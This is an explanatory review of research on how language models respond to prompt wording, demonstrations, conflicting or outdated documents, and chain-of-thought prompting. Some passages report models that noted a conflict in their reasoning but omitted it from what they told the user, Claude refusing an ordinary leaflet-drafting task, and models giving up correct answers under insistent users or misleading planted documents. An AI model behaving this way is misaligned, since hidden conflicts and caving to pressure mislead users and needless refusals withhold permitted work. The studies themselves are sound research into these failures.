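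*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent test of format. It altered questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the right answer. The prompts included no demonstrations. The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost to the most damaging change of each type, averaged over the benchmarks. Padding means extra spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt, and added context includes personas and emotional phrases.

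| Model | Typos and word changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion weights | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Padding, the change most similar to those Sclar and colleagues studied, lowered the scores of the two closed models a little and those of the small open models a lot. Typos and damaged words lowered every model's score by a similar amount. These are worst cases, so a typical change lowers scores less. Writing out steps helped only slightly, reducing Claude Opus 4.5's average loss on the most harmful word changes from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

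Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, tested four families of open models on factual questions and on questions about opinions and values. They measured consistency, the share of prompt versions that gave a model's most common answer. When the layout changed, consistency was 0.87 on factual questions and 0.74 on opinion questions. When the prompt was paraphrased, it was 0.94 and 0.89. Opinions that change with the layout are weak evidence of a model's values.

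They also report that reordering the answer options cut consistency on factual questions to 0.485, which is hard to believe. The most common answer to a question is at least as frequent as the right one, so the models could have got at most 48.5% right. But Hua and colleagues found that four small open models got 83% to 90% right on ARC-Challenge, and ARC is one of the three factual datasets here. The scoring may have counted an answer as different when only its letter had changed.

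### Steady accuracy, changing answers

A model can keep the same accuracy under every prompt and still change many of its answers, if it loses as many right ones as it gains. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) calls this prompt multiplicity. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, Llama-2-13B-Chat got about 35% right however the answer options were shuffled, with a standard deviation of less than half a percentage point, but it changed its answer at least once on about 60% of the questions. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had almost the same accuracy but changed its answer on only 31%.

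To separate stable errors from those that depend on the prompt, they calculate the chance that two randomly chosen prompts give the same answer to a question. If nine prompts in ten give A and one gives B, the chance is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If six give A and four give B, it is 0.52. They treat an answer as stable at 0.8 or above and as random below that, even if the benchmark's standard prompt produces the right answer.

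In one Med-HALT question, a pregnant woman may have Lyme disease. Llama-3-8B changed its answer when the order of the options changed, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct always chose tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy. Asking again would not expose the second error, just as it would not expose a popular misconception. Ganesh and colleagues also tested four methods of detecting hallucinations from a model's uncertainty. The scores separated stable answers from unstable ones more reliably than they separated right answers from wrong ones.

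Their models were old, and they scored answers by the probabilities of the options, a method that Hua and colleagues criticise. But the human grading by Hua and colleagues shows a milder form of the same effect. Across 12 templates, 27% of questions got at least one right answer and at least one wrong one. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the figure was 48%.

Searching for a single best wording will not stop answers from varying with the prompt. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) tested four models and found that a single template was rarely the best or the worst for every question. On average, the interaction between wording and question accounted for 54% of the variability on individual questions. Sadrieh instead reduced the variation through training. Different phrasings of a task often push the same weight in opposite directions, and resolving these conflicts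 nearly halved the variation in models whose weights were all trainable.

Wording can also make a particular kind of error more likely. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, asked 17 open models for code that could not exist, such as code that uses a made-up software package. Phrasing the request as routine work instead of a question raised the share of responses with invented content by 21 percentage points.

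### Choosing similar examples, or using hundreds

Picking different examples for each question can improve the prompt. *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models* (2024) describes a method in which a language model turns the question and each available example into a list of numbers. Software then selects the examples whose lists are most similar to the question's. This can raise accuracy, but the model remains sensitive to the order of the examples.

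Choosing examples similar to the query helps most when there are many labels and few demonstrations. In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) sorted bank customers' queries into 77 categories, using demonstrations that shared words with each query. With one demonstration, this method beat random choice by 51.5 points. A random example seldom has the correct label, but a similar query often does, so a model can be right just by copying the label.

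To make results more stable, Schoch and Ji selected examples that did well in many different orders. The results were steady, but accuracy was lower than with random examples.

Longer context windows made many-shot learning possible, in which the prompt contains hundreds or thousands of demonstrations. Bertsch and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 with an 80,000-token context window. Going from 10 demonstrations to 1,000 raised its accuracy by an average of 36.8 points across five classification datasets. Reordering 1,000 demonstrations changed fewer than half as many answers as reordering 10. The advantage of choosing demonstrations similar to the input also shrank, to 4.9 points on the bank queries with 1,500 demonstrations.

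The model did almost as well when it processed the demonstrations in separate blocks, without comparing distant ones. Bertsch and colleagues take this as a sign that it mostly looks up relevant examples rather than combining them all into one complex rule. Some orders still hurt performance. Grouping 1,169 demonstrations by label lowered the score of another version of Llama-2 by 25.7 points.

*Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) reports similar results for two Gemini 1.5 models and Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights. With 64 examples, four selection methods beat random choice by a statistically significant margin in only 18 of 216 comparisons, and ordering the examples by similarity made no clear difference. Accuracy levelled off as more examples were added and began to fall as the prompt approached the model's context limit.

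The benefit depends on the task. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024), Gemini 1.5 Pro gained 38 points over zero-shot on satellite images but got no clear benefit on a dataset about drugs. *Can Long-Context Language Models Subsume Retrieval, RAG, SQL, and More?* (2024) describes steady gains for Gemini on questions about dates, which draw on knowledge, and none on some puzzles that need more reasoning. For demonstrations with worked solutions, *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) found that similarity to the question is a poor guide and that order matters even in long prompts. (With strong models, worked solutions can even lower accuracy.)

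Many-shot prompts also need more computation, because the model has to take thousands of extra tokens into account for every answer. A fixed set of examples can stay in memory between questions, unlike a set chosen for each question. Stronger models may need fewer examples. When Bertsch and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights up to 3,000 demonstrations of a task with 151 labels, accuracy levelled off early. Part of the gain came from learning which labels were allowed.

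### Benchmark scores from a single prompt

Small differences between benchmark scores can depend on the prompt. Suppose one model is 2 points better than another on average, and each model's score varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the variations are independent and follow a bell curve, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²) = 2.8 points. A test with one prompt would rank the worse model first about 24% of the time. Averaging the scores over ten prompts would reduce this to about 1%.

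Even when two models get the same prompt, its format can change which one scores higher, because a format that suits one may not suit the other. Sclar and colleagues found that when either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points, another format gave the other model a lead of at least 2 points in 14% of cases. Romanou and colleagues found that a single change to the prompt altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. Better scoring removes some of this variation. When Hua and colleagues switched to a judge that read the answers, the average correlation between rankings under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 for four open models on ARC-Challenge.

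Sclar and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the range of scores across plausible formats. However, even a narrow range does not show which answers stayed the same. Ganesh and colleagues found accuracies of around 25% to 30% on Med-HALT and TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions, but the models answered only 15% to 20% of the questions both correctly and consistently.

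## When a model copies false examples or strays from the evidence it was given

The experiments described earlier show that demonstrations with flipped labels can push a large model's accuracy far below chance. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) looked for where in the network this happens. They gave 11 models, with 0.4 to 20 billion weights, demonstrations from 14 text-classification datasets. In the misleading prompts, every label was wrong in a consistent way. For example, all the sports stories in a news task might be labelled "business". After 40 such demonstrations, GPT-J's accuracy was 28 points lower than after 40 correct ones. When only half the labels were wrong, the gap was 12 points. On tasks with more than two labels, the model tended to give the same wrong label as the demonstrations, which means it was copying the error and not just making more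 mistakes.

### Where true and false demonstrations part

A transformer normally turns its hidden state into token probabilities only after the last layer. The logit lens applies the same final step to the hidden state after an earlier layer, which gives the answer the model would produce if it stopped there. Halawi and colleagues used it to measure accuracy at every depth. In the early layers, accuracy was about the same with true and false demonstrations. From what they call a critical layer onward, accuracy kept rising with true demonstrations but fell with false ones. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, this split began between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets.

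Stopping early therefore helped when the labels were wrong. Cutting off GPT-J after layer 16 raised its average accuracy from 37.4% to 47.7% with wrong labels and lowered it by only 1.5 points with correct ones. For GPT2-XL and GPT-NeoX, the gain with wrong labels was less than 3 points. Switching off only the late attention heads worked almost as well as removing the late layers, so Halawi and colleagues looked for individual heads.

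The researchers found false induction heads with a toy task in which "tomato", "garlic" and "kale" were all labeled "sport". When the next item was "beet", certain attention heads attended to the labels of the earlier vegetables and made "sport" more likely. These heads work like ordinary induction heads, except that they match items of the same kind and copy a wrong label. Removing five of them from GPT-J, about 1% of its heads, reduced the accuracy gap between true and false demonstrations by 38.9% on average and hardly affected accuracy with true ones. Removing five random heads barely helped. The researchers chose the five heads using only the toy task, so the same heads seem to copy labels in many tasks.

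Most of the gap remained, though, and when only half the labels were wrong, removing the heads closed just 15% of it. Part of the shortfall may come from the method, because setting a head's output to zero can leave later layers with a state unlike any that occurred in training. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) avoids this by replacing each head's output with its average. It covers three models with 7 billion weights that take both images and text. The prompt asked for a description of, say, four waterlilies in a picture of three, and the test used only pictures that the model had counted correctly when asked directly. The models repeated the false number in 43% to 64% of cases. Removing three to ten heads reduced this to between 1% and 10% without harming normal counting. Many of these heads were in the first layers, not the late ones, so copying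 doesn't have one fixed location.

Following inverted labels is not always an error, since some users want the labels inverted. To check whether the models were simply learning new names for the classes, Halawi and colleagues labelled film reviews "A" and "B". Stopping the models at the middle layers then gave accuracy no better than chance, but it beat chance when the labels were ordinary words used wrongly. With ordinary words, the middle layers therefore favoured the true answer before the late layers replaced it.

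### When the prompt contradicts what the model knows

A false document in the prompt creates a similar conflict, this time with a fact stored in the weights. A model can go wrong by following a false document or by overriding a true one. *ClashEval* (2024) measured both errors, using questions where either the document or the model's own answer was right, but not both.

| Model | Followed a false document | Overrode a true document |
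|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 49.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 5.7% |

These 2024 models were far more likely to accept a falsehood than to reject a truth. In other experiments, Longpre and colleagues (2021) found that models ignored a contradicting passage about 47% of the time, while Jian Xie and colleagues (2024) found that models followed one about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, attributes the difference to the passages. Longpre and colleaguesקswapped a name in an existing text, which left clues that something was wrong, whereas Xie and colleagues used fluent, consistent passages.

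Jeripity Venkata then kept the false statement the same and changed its context. In one condition, a sentence such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter" came directly before the question. In another, the model first answered the question itself and was given the sentence in the next turn. In a third, which used 100 of the 450 questions, the prompt included a warning that the document might contain errors and an instruction for the model to use its own knowledge. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

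| Model | Sentence alone | After its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

When the prompt said to use only the document, every model gave the false answer every time, as it should have. The figures in the first column may therefore reflect how the models interpreted the request as much as what they would accept as true, since a false sentence followed by a question about it looks a lot like a reading exercise.

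Missing knowledge explains some of the deference too, because without any document the models got only 40% to 62% of the questions right. It can't explain all of it, because when the prompt restated its earlier answer, GPT-5.5 still switched to the false one on 98% of the questions it had originally got right. Once a model had answered for itself, it kept its answer more often if the subject was well known. Claude gave up its answer on 95% of questions about obscure subjects and 72% of those about well-known ones.

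In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro with plausible documents they had written to support wrong answers on health, psychology or economics. To rule out ignorance as a cause of errors, they used only questions that all the models reliably answered correctly. On multiple-choice questions, the models mostly chose the document's answer, although GPT-5.4 and Claude kept their own more often than the others. Only about a third of responses mentioned a conflict. Gemini and the two open models, Qwen and DeepSeek, often noted it in their reasoning but left it out of the explanation for the user.

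Luo and colleagues also embedded the documents in everyday requests, such as drafting an official leaflet. Claude tended to refuse, while GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the claim. As the documents became more plausible, and a user would be less likely to spot the error alone, the share of responses that flagged them fell from nearly all to about a quarter.

A document that was once true can also mislead a model after it goes out of date. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and platform rules, each with official sources for the old and new positions. One outdated document overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. Instructing the models to follow the document raised these figures to 66% and 75%. GPT-5.5 lost 74 of 83 correct medical answers, though it may also have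 been instructed to follow the document.

Ahmed and colleagues kept the old document fixed and moved the date of the question from before the advice changed to after it, and the models' answers barely shifted. The large models seldom worked out from the dates alone that the old advice had expired, but they could apply an expiry date stated in the prompt. When given one, Qwen2.5-72B switched correctly in all 50 cases and Llama-3.1-70B in at least 47.

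The opposite error, overriding a true document, was rare in the same study, where four open models followed up-to-date evidence in 97% to 100% of trials. It can still matter when the prompt states a new fact only briefly. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of a model that learned in training that Argentina are the football world champions and must rely on the prompt for the fact that Spain won in 2026. In the paper's tests of 31 open models with short false statements, such as a wrong capital city, the models gave the memorised answer about 24% of the time on average, and larger models did so more often. This tendency protects against falsehoods but could make it harder to update a fact with a single sentence.

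Their results also make it hard to say how strongly a model follows its prompt in general. Changing only the form of the question, for example to "Of course, the capital of Poland is", moved the share of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points in Qwen3-14B. A fluent passage supporting the false claim made every model more likely to accept it. Further training after pretraining made one version of Ministral rely more on memory, but made Qwen3 rely on it less. In line with Halawi and colleagues' finding, the memorised answer and the prompt's answer separated clearly under the logit lens only in the second half of the network.

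Permitting a model to use its stored knowledge may not be enough when the context is wrong. According to *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a Qwen and a Llama model with this permission answered only 8.2% and 12.0% of questions correctly in such cases, although they could answer all of them unaided. The closed models in Jeripity Venkata's test did much better, but they were instructed to prefer their own knowledge.

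### False statements that linger

Correcting a false statement does not fully cancel its effect. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) describes prompts such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." It compares them with prompts in which Thursday is the day of a different event. In eight of nine models, with up to 70 billion weights, the withdrawn statement raised the odds of "Thursday" over "Monday" by a factor of about 2 to 10. The model may still answer "Monday", but by a smaller margin.

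A conversation can make this worse, because the model's own replies become part of the prompt. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, had a simulated user contradict correct answers in up to four increasingly insistent messages. Eight small open models accepted the false answer in 52% to 96% of cases. Recovery varied widely when the models were asked again in the same conversation. A 7-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1 correctly answered all 62 questions on which it had accepted the false answer. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights recovered in only 8% of cases, compared with 89% in a fresh conversation. When the wording of the last question was kept fixed, Llama answered 16 of 46 questions correctly with the full history and 42 of 46 with a neutral one.

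### Following a rule and staying grounded in evidence

A model can follow a rule in its prompt and then contradict a document in the same prompt. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, asked whether different mechanisms produce the two outcomes. They studied Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using documents from RAGTruth, a collection of annotated hallucinations, and rules about the format and content of a reply.

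Their basic tool is a pair of prompts that differ in only one span of text. When the span is a rule, one prompt might ask for the answer in JSON, a structured data format, and the other for a bulleted list. When the span is evidence, one document might support the year 2024 and the other 2029. Since the rest of the prompt is identical, any difference inside the model comes from that span.

They first tested whether the model's hidden state contains what the span specifies. They took the hidden state at the end of the first prompt and subtracted the hidden state at the end of the second. They then added this difference back while the model processed the second prompt, and checked whether it chose the same next token as it would have under the first. This worked in 98% of cases on average for rules and 81% for evidence, while differences taken from a span of the wrong kind worked in only 15%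 and 21%. These rates measure how often a single token choice was restored, not how often the model obeys rules or sticks to evidence. The two averages come from different tasks, so the gap between them is weak evidence that models handle rules better than facts.

Next they measured how the span reaches the output. From the weighted sums that attention heads compute, they kept only the terms that come from the span. These make up the span's contribution, *B*:

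*B* = Σ (attention weight × information copied), over all heads and all tokens in the span

Let Δ*B* be the difference in this contribution between the two prompts, and let *g* measure how strongly the log-probability of a given output token responds to a small change in *B*. The span then changes that log-probability by approximately

Σ |*g*| × |Δ*B*| × cos *θ*

where the sum runs over layers and token positions and *θ* is the angle between *g* and Δ*B*. The formula gives two conditions for a real effect. The terms must be large enough, and they must mostly agree in sign. Three terms of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 add up to 2.4, which makes the token about 11 times as probable. With 0.9, −0.8 and 0.1 the sum is only 0.2, and the span has almost no effect even though two of its terms are large. In the models, Δ*B* grew with depth while the sensitivity *g* shrank, so the effect peaked in the middle to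 late layers.

Removing the span's contribution during generation confirmed that it matters. The models followed the required format every time with the contribution, but in under 5% of cases without it. Facts they had taken correctly from a document still appeared in only 10% to 17% of cases. Chen and colleagues also took real hallucinations, cut the text just before the false fact and let the models continue. The models chose the supported fact about 62% of the time, but only 8% to 14% of the time when the document's contribution was removed.

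According to Chen and colleagues, rules and evidence affect the output through the same mechanism but at different points. A JSON rule has to outweigh the alternatives at every bracket and field name, while a document has to do so mainly at the few tokens where the model writes the fact. Even if the model represents the fact correctly, it can still write a different token there if that token has more support.

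Whether a failed choice can be corrected depends partly on how much less probable the right token is than its strongest rival. In failed evidence choices, it was typically about 20 times less probable, and adding the document's contribution again at double strength made the model choose the right token in 44% of cases. In failed rule choices, it was around two million times less probable, and even 16-fold amplification corrected none. For real hallucinations, fourfold amplification raised the share of continuations that stated the supported fact from 29% to 58%, while a random change of the same size did not help. The probability gap isn't the only factor, because among failures with similar gaps, amplification corrected 48% of the evidence choices but only 6.5% of the choices of a label from demonstrations.

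Those labels came from another test, in which the demonstrations implied the rule and the researchers reassigned the labels among the classes. The models followed the demonstrated assignment on 79% to 85% of film reviews and 66% to 73% of questions sorted by type. The label tokens alone accounted for more than 90% of the effect, which fits the label-copying heads that Halawi and colleagues found. It is less clear that this counts as copying a falsehood, because accuracy was similar under both assignments, which suggests that the labels had little meaning of their own.

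Another test showed that a document in the prompt can have little influence on a model's answer. The prompt included two conflicting sources and marked one as primary. The models preferred the primary source's answer in only 28% to 35% of cases. Qwen preferred it in 28% of cases, compared with 26% when the prompt included neither source.

The analysis covers three open models with 7 to 8 billion weights, and much larger models or reasoning models may work differently. The formula is also a first-order approximation that treats the effect as linear and leaves out indirect effects through other tokens. It predicted the direction of the span's total effect on a response in 94% to 97% of cases for evidence, but in only 77% to 91% for rules.

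### Demonstrations that never say "I don't know"

Most few-shot prompts answer every example question. This could teach a model to always answer, and examples of "I don't know" could teach it to abstain. A limited search found no experiment that isolates either effect.

The closest evidence is about instructions. *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (2023) found that a hint in the prompt made models better at recognising questions that the supplied text could not answer, with or without demonstrations. Performance on answerable questions mostly fell only slightly. But instructions help less when the text contains a convincing false answer. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) gave three small models passages containing planted false answers. When the models answered, 59.6% of their answers repeated the planted falsehood and only 4.3% were right.

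A model may also fail to abstain even though its hidden states contain the information it needs. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models distinguish internally between solvable and unsolvable problems, yet often don't decline the unsolvable ones. Demonstrations might help with this, since they are good at showing which kinds of answer are allowed. (Scoring rules that reward guessing push the other way.)

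The Bayesian account of in-context learning suggests that the choice of questions in the demonstrations would affect whether a model infers that it should always answer. Suppose a model assigns equal prior probability to two tasks, "always answer" and "decline when unsure", and a cautious person would decline 30% of questions as hard as those in the prompt. Eight answered demonstrations are then about 17 times (1/0.7⁸) as probable under "always answer" as under "decline when unsure". If all eight questions are easy, a cautious person would answer them too, so the demonstrations don't favor either task.

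Adding "I don't know" to the examples might also make models decline questions they could have answered, through majority label bias or recency bias. A proper test would compare a prompt that puts "I don't know" after questions the model cannot answer with one that puts it after randomly chosen questions. It would count the right answers lost as well as the wrong ones avoided. If the model declined the same questions equally often with both prompts, it would have learned to repeat the phrase rather than to identify questions it cannot answer.

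## What writing out steps adds, and the tasks on which it hurts

Writing out steps lets a model do more calculations in sequence before it answers. A transformer with 50 layers runs each token through every layer once. A longer prompt adds computation, but the model does it in parallel, so no result can pass through more than 50 layers before the first token of the answer. Each token the model writes becomes input, which lets the first layer use what the last layer produced. A chain of 200 tokens therefore allows up to 200 × 50 = 10,000 layers in sequence.

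The parity of a string of bits is a simple example. It is 1 if the string has an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. A model can find the parity of 101101 by writing down the parity so far after each bit:

| Bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity so far | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each entry depends only on the previous entry and the next bit, so the thousandth step is as easy as the second. (A single slip reverses every entry after it.)

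To answer without steps, the model has to process all the bits at once. An attention head could average them, which gives 0.500 for 500 ones in 1,000 bits and 0.501 for 501. In a string of a million bits, one extra 1 changes the average by only a millionth. If the model stores numbers to a fixed number of digits, it cannot distinguish an odd count of 1s from an even one when the string is long enough.

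### What the theorems prove

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that this limit applies to every method, including averaging. They compare a transformer to a circuit, a network of logic gates whose depth is the longest path from input to output. If a transformer has a fixed number of layers and stores each number in a fixed number of bits, a fixed-depth circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can reproduce anything it does in one pass. Such circuits need an enormous number of gates to compute parity for long strings. Every transformer of this kind therefore fails to compute parity in one pass on long enough strings, however it is trained.

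With *T* written steps, such a transformer can compute anything that a circuit of *T* gates can. In the proof, each step computes one gate's value. The model's record of its position in the text identifies the next gate and the two earlier values it needs. Attention fetches those values, the rest of the layer combines them, and the model writes the result where later steps can read it. Parity takes a few gates per bit, so the number of steps only has to grow in proportion to the string's length. The proof allows different weights for each input length, but a real model has to use the same weights for all of them.

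Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, had already proved similar results for two school exercises, evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations. They let the model's numerical precision grow slowly with the input length, so that it can count its tokens exactly. Their negative result relies on a widely believed conjecture, TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, which means that circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length can solve problems that fixed-depth circuits of reasonable size cannot, even with gates that take a majority vote. If the conjecture holds, a transformer of any fixed depth will fail on long enough expressions when it answers directly, unless its width grows faster than any power of the length.

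A model with five layers of fixed width can evaluate arithmetic expressions of any length if it writes out the steps. For (7 − 3) × (2 + 4), it writes 4 × (2 + 4), then 4 × 6, then 24, doing one operation at a time and copying the rest. In the proof, numbers wrap around at a prime, like hours on a clock, so each fits in one token. Feng and colleagues extended the result to dynamic programming, which solves a problem by storing and reusing the answers to smaller ones. One example is finding the fewest edits that turn one word into another.

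*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) examines how many steps a model needs. The table gives its results for an input of *n* tokens.

| Number of written steps | Steps for 1,000 tokens | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems within reach of fixed-depth circuits with majority gates |
| Proportional to log *n* | About 10 | At most problems that need very little memory |
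| Proportional to *n* | About 1,000 | Among others, every task for a machine with a fixed number of states, such as parity |
| Any fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² | About 1,000,000 | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem on which a logarithmic number of steps would help, so a very short chain may add little on long inputs. A chain that requires a million passes through a large model would rarely be practical.

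The upper limits in the table hold for ordinary transformers, but the proofs of what writing out steps makes possible use a slightly modified design. In that design, each attention head divides its attention equally among the tokens it selects, no token can attend to itself, and each layer can rescale just part of the hidden state. Real models come close to some of these conditions but don't meet them exactly.

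### What training can find

The theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. For example, *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) notes that some kinds of transformer can compute parity without writing out steps if their numbers are precise enough. In practice, training seldom produces such a model for long strings.

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) traces the difficulty of learning parity to the fact that flipping any one bit flips the answer. On long inputs, weights that respond so strongly to every bit are fragile. A tiny change to them makes the model compute something else, so gradient descent has trouble settling on them. Written steps remove most of the difficulty, because each step depends on only two values.

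Kim and Suzuki (2024) proved in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* that a one-layer transformer needs many updates to learn the parity of some of its input bits when it is trained only on final answers. They also proved that a single update is enough if the training data includes the intermediate parities and the model sees the correct earlier ones at each step.

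Writing out intermediate results can help because the model reuses them, not only because they give it more to learn from in training. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues tested this by training small transformers in three ways. Some learned only the final answers, some also learned to predict the intermediate results but could not write them down and use them, and some wrote them out as a chain of thought. On a task that combines many reorderings of five objects, which should need serial computation, only the models that wrote out a chain did well. The others mostly had an accuracy of about 20%, the same as guessing.

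This also suggests why meaningless extra tokens don't help. Wei and colleagues, who introduced chain-of-thought prompting, asked a model to write a row of dots instead of its reasoning, and it did no better than when it answered directly. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues point out that dots carry no intermediate result for the next step to use.

Feng and colleagues trained small transformers on a million examples of each of four tasks, including arithmetic and linear equations. Models trained to write out steps were nearly perfectly accurate with only three layers. Models trained to give just the answer mostly scored below 60%, even with five layers. A fully correct solution to equations with five unknowns took about 500 tokens, so the model trained on steps could sustain a long calculation.

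### Where the gains are

If writing out steps helps by letting a model do one operation after another, it should help most with calculations and least with questions that need a single fact or association. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin et al., 2024) found this pattern in 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers.

| Type of task | Direct answer | With steps | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
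| Symbolic reasoning | – | – | 14.2 |
| Mathematics | – | – | 12.3 |
| Logic | – | – | 6.9 |
| These three together | 45.5% | 56.9% | 11.4 |
| All other types | 56.1% | 56.8% | 0.7 |

They also tested 14 models on 20 datasets. Gains from writing out steps reached 66.9 points on GSM8K but were close to zero on commonsense and reading questions. One commonsense question asks where on a river you can hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day. The answer, a waterfall, takes some thought but no long series of intermediate results.

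On MMLU, a large collection of exam questions in many subjects, up to 95% of the gain from writing out steps came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response. Sprague and colleagues separated planning, such as turning a word problem into equations, from carrying out the plan, and found that writing out steps helped mainly with carrying it out. A model that wrote the equations and passed them to a program did better still, as one would expect if the model's weakness is in the calculation.

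The comparison favours writing out steps because it uses far more computation than answering directly. A fairer test might give the direct method several attempts. This makes the gain of 0.7 points outside mathematics and logic even less impressive.

### Why the instruction now adds little

In 2022, adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised text-davinci-002's score on GSM8K by 30 points. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, a 2025 Wharton School report, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues tested a similar instruction on newer models. They asked eight models 198 GPQA science questions, each 25 times with "Think step by step" and 25 times with an instruction to answer directly.

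| Model | Change in average score (points) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +13.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | +11.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +4.4 (not statistically significant) |
| o4-mini (reasoning model) | +3.1 |
| o3-mini (reasoning model) | +2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (reasoning model) | −3.3 |

The reasoning models took 20% to 80% longer with the instruction. They had already learned to write long chains, so the three-point gain measures only the effect of a further request to think. Training them to reason brought far larger gains, as o3-mini's competition results showed. Many of the other models also wrote some steps by default. For them, much of the measured gain arose because the comparison prompt forbade steps.

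Writing out steps can also make answers less consistent. When Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote steps, the share of questions it answered correctly in all 25 attempts was 17.2 percentage points lower. Average accuracy can rise even when consistency falls. Suppose a model answers one question correctly in all 25 attempts and another in none. If writing steps changes these counts to 23 and 10, the average rises from 50% to 66%, but the model no longer answers either question correctly every time. A user who asks an easy question once may therefore be more likely to get a wrong answer.

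### Worked solutions can get in the way

A model that already writes good steps may also do worse when the prompt includes steps written by someone else. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested three models on GSM8K with up to 16 randomly chosen worked solutions in the prompt. The solutions came either from the benchmark's training set or from the model itself, which had written them in response to "Let's think step by step". The table shows the best score for each type of prompt.

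| Model | Problem only | "Let's think step by step" | Solutions from the dataset | The model's own solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% | 91.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% | 84.4% |

Mathstral, a model specialised in mathematics, lost almost ten points when it was given solutions from the dataset as examples. Pushkin and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between guidance and distraction. Worked solutions show a model that it should reason in steps, but they also push it to copy an unfamiliar style and format, so a model that doesn't need the guidance is only distracted. The last column supports this explanation, since Mathstral recovered nearly all of the loss when the examples were in its own style.

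Llama did need guidance. In one problem, it first gave a wrong answer of 16 litres, then worked out the correct 15, and then went back to 16. Worked solutions from the dataset raised its score by 13 points, but the short instruction to think step by step raised it slightly more, so the guidance helped mainly by getting Llama to start with the steps. Only Llama's own solutions improved the score further.

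Qwen's drop in score with examples depends heavily on how the researchers extracted its answers. With one example, it scored 3.0% when a program looked for the dataset's answer format, but the same solutions scored 86.9% when the researchers asked the model to restate its final answer as a number. Pushkin and colleagues write that Qwen scored at most 83.4% with examples, but their results include 87.6% with four examples, one point below its score without any. Mathstral's drop is more convincing because both extraction methods gave about the same score with eight examples.

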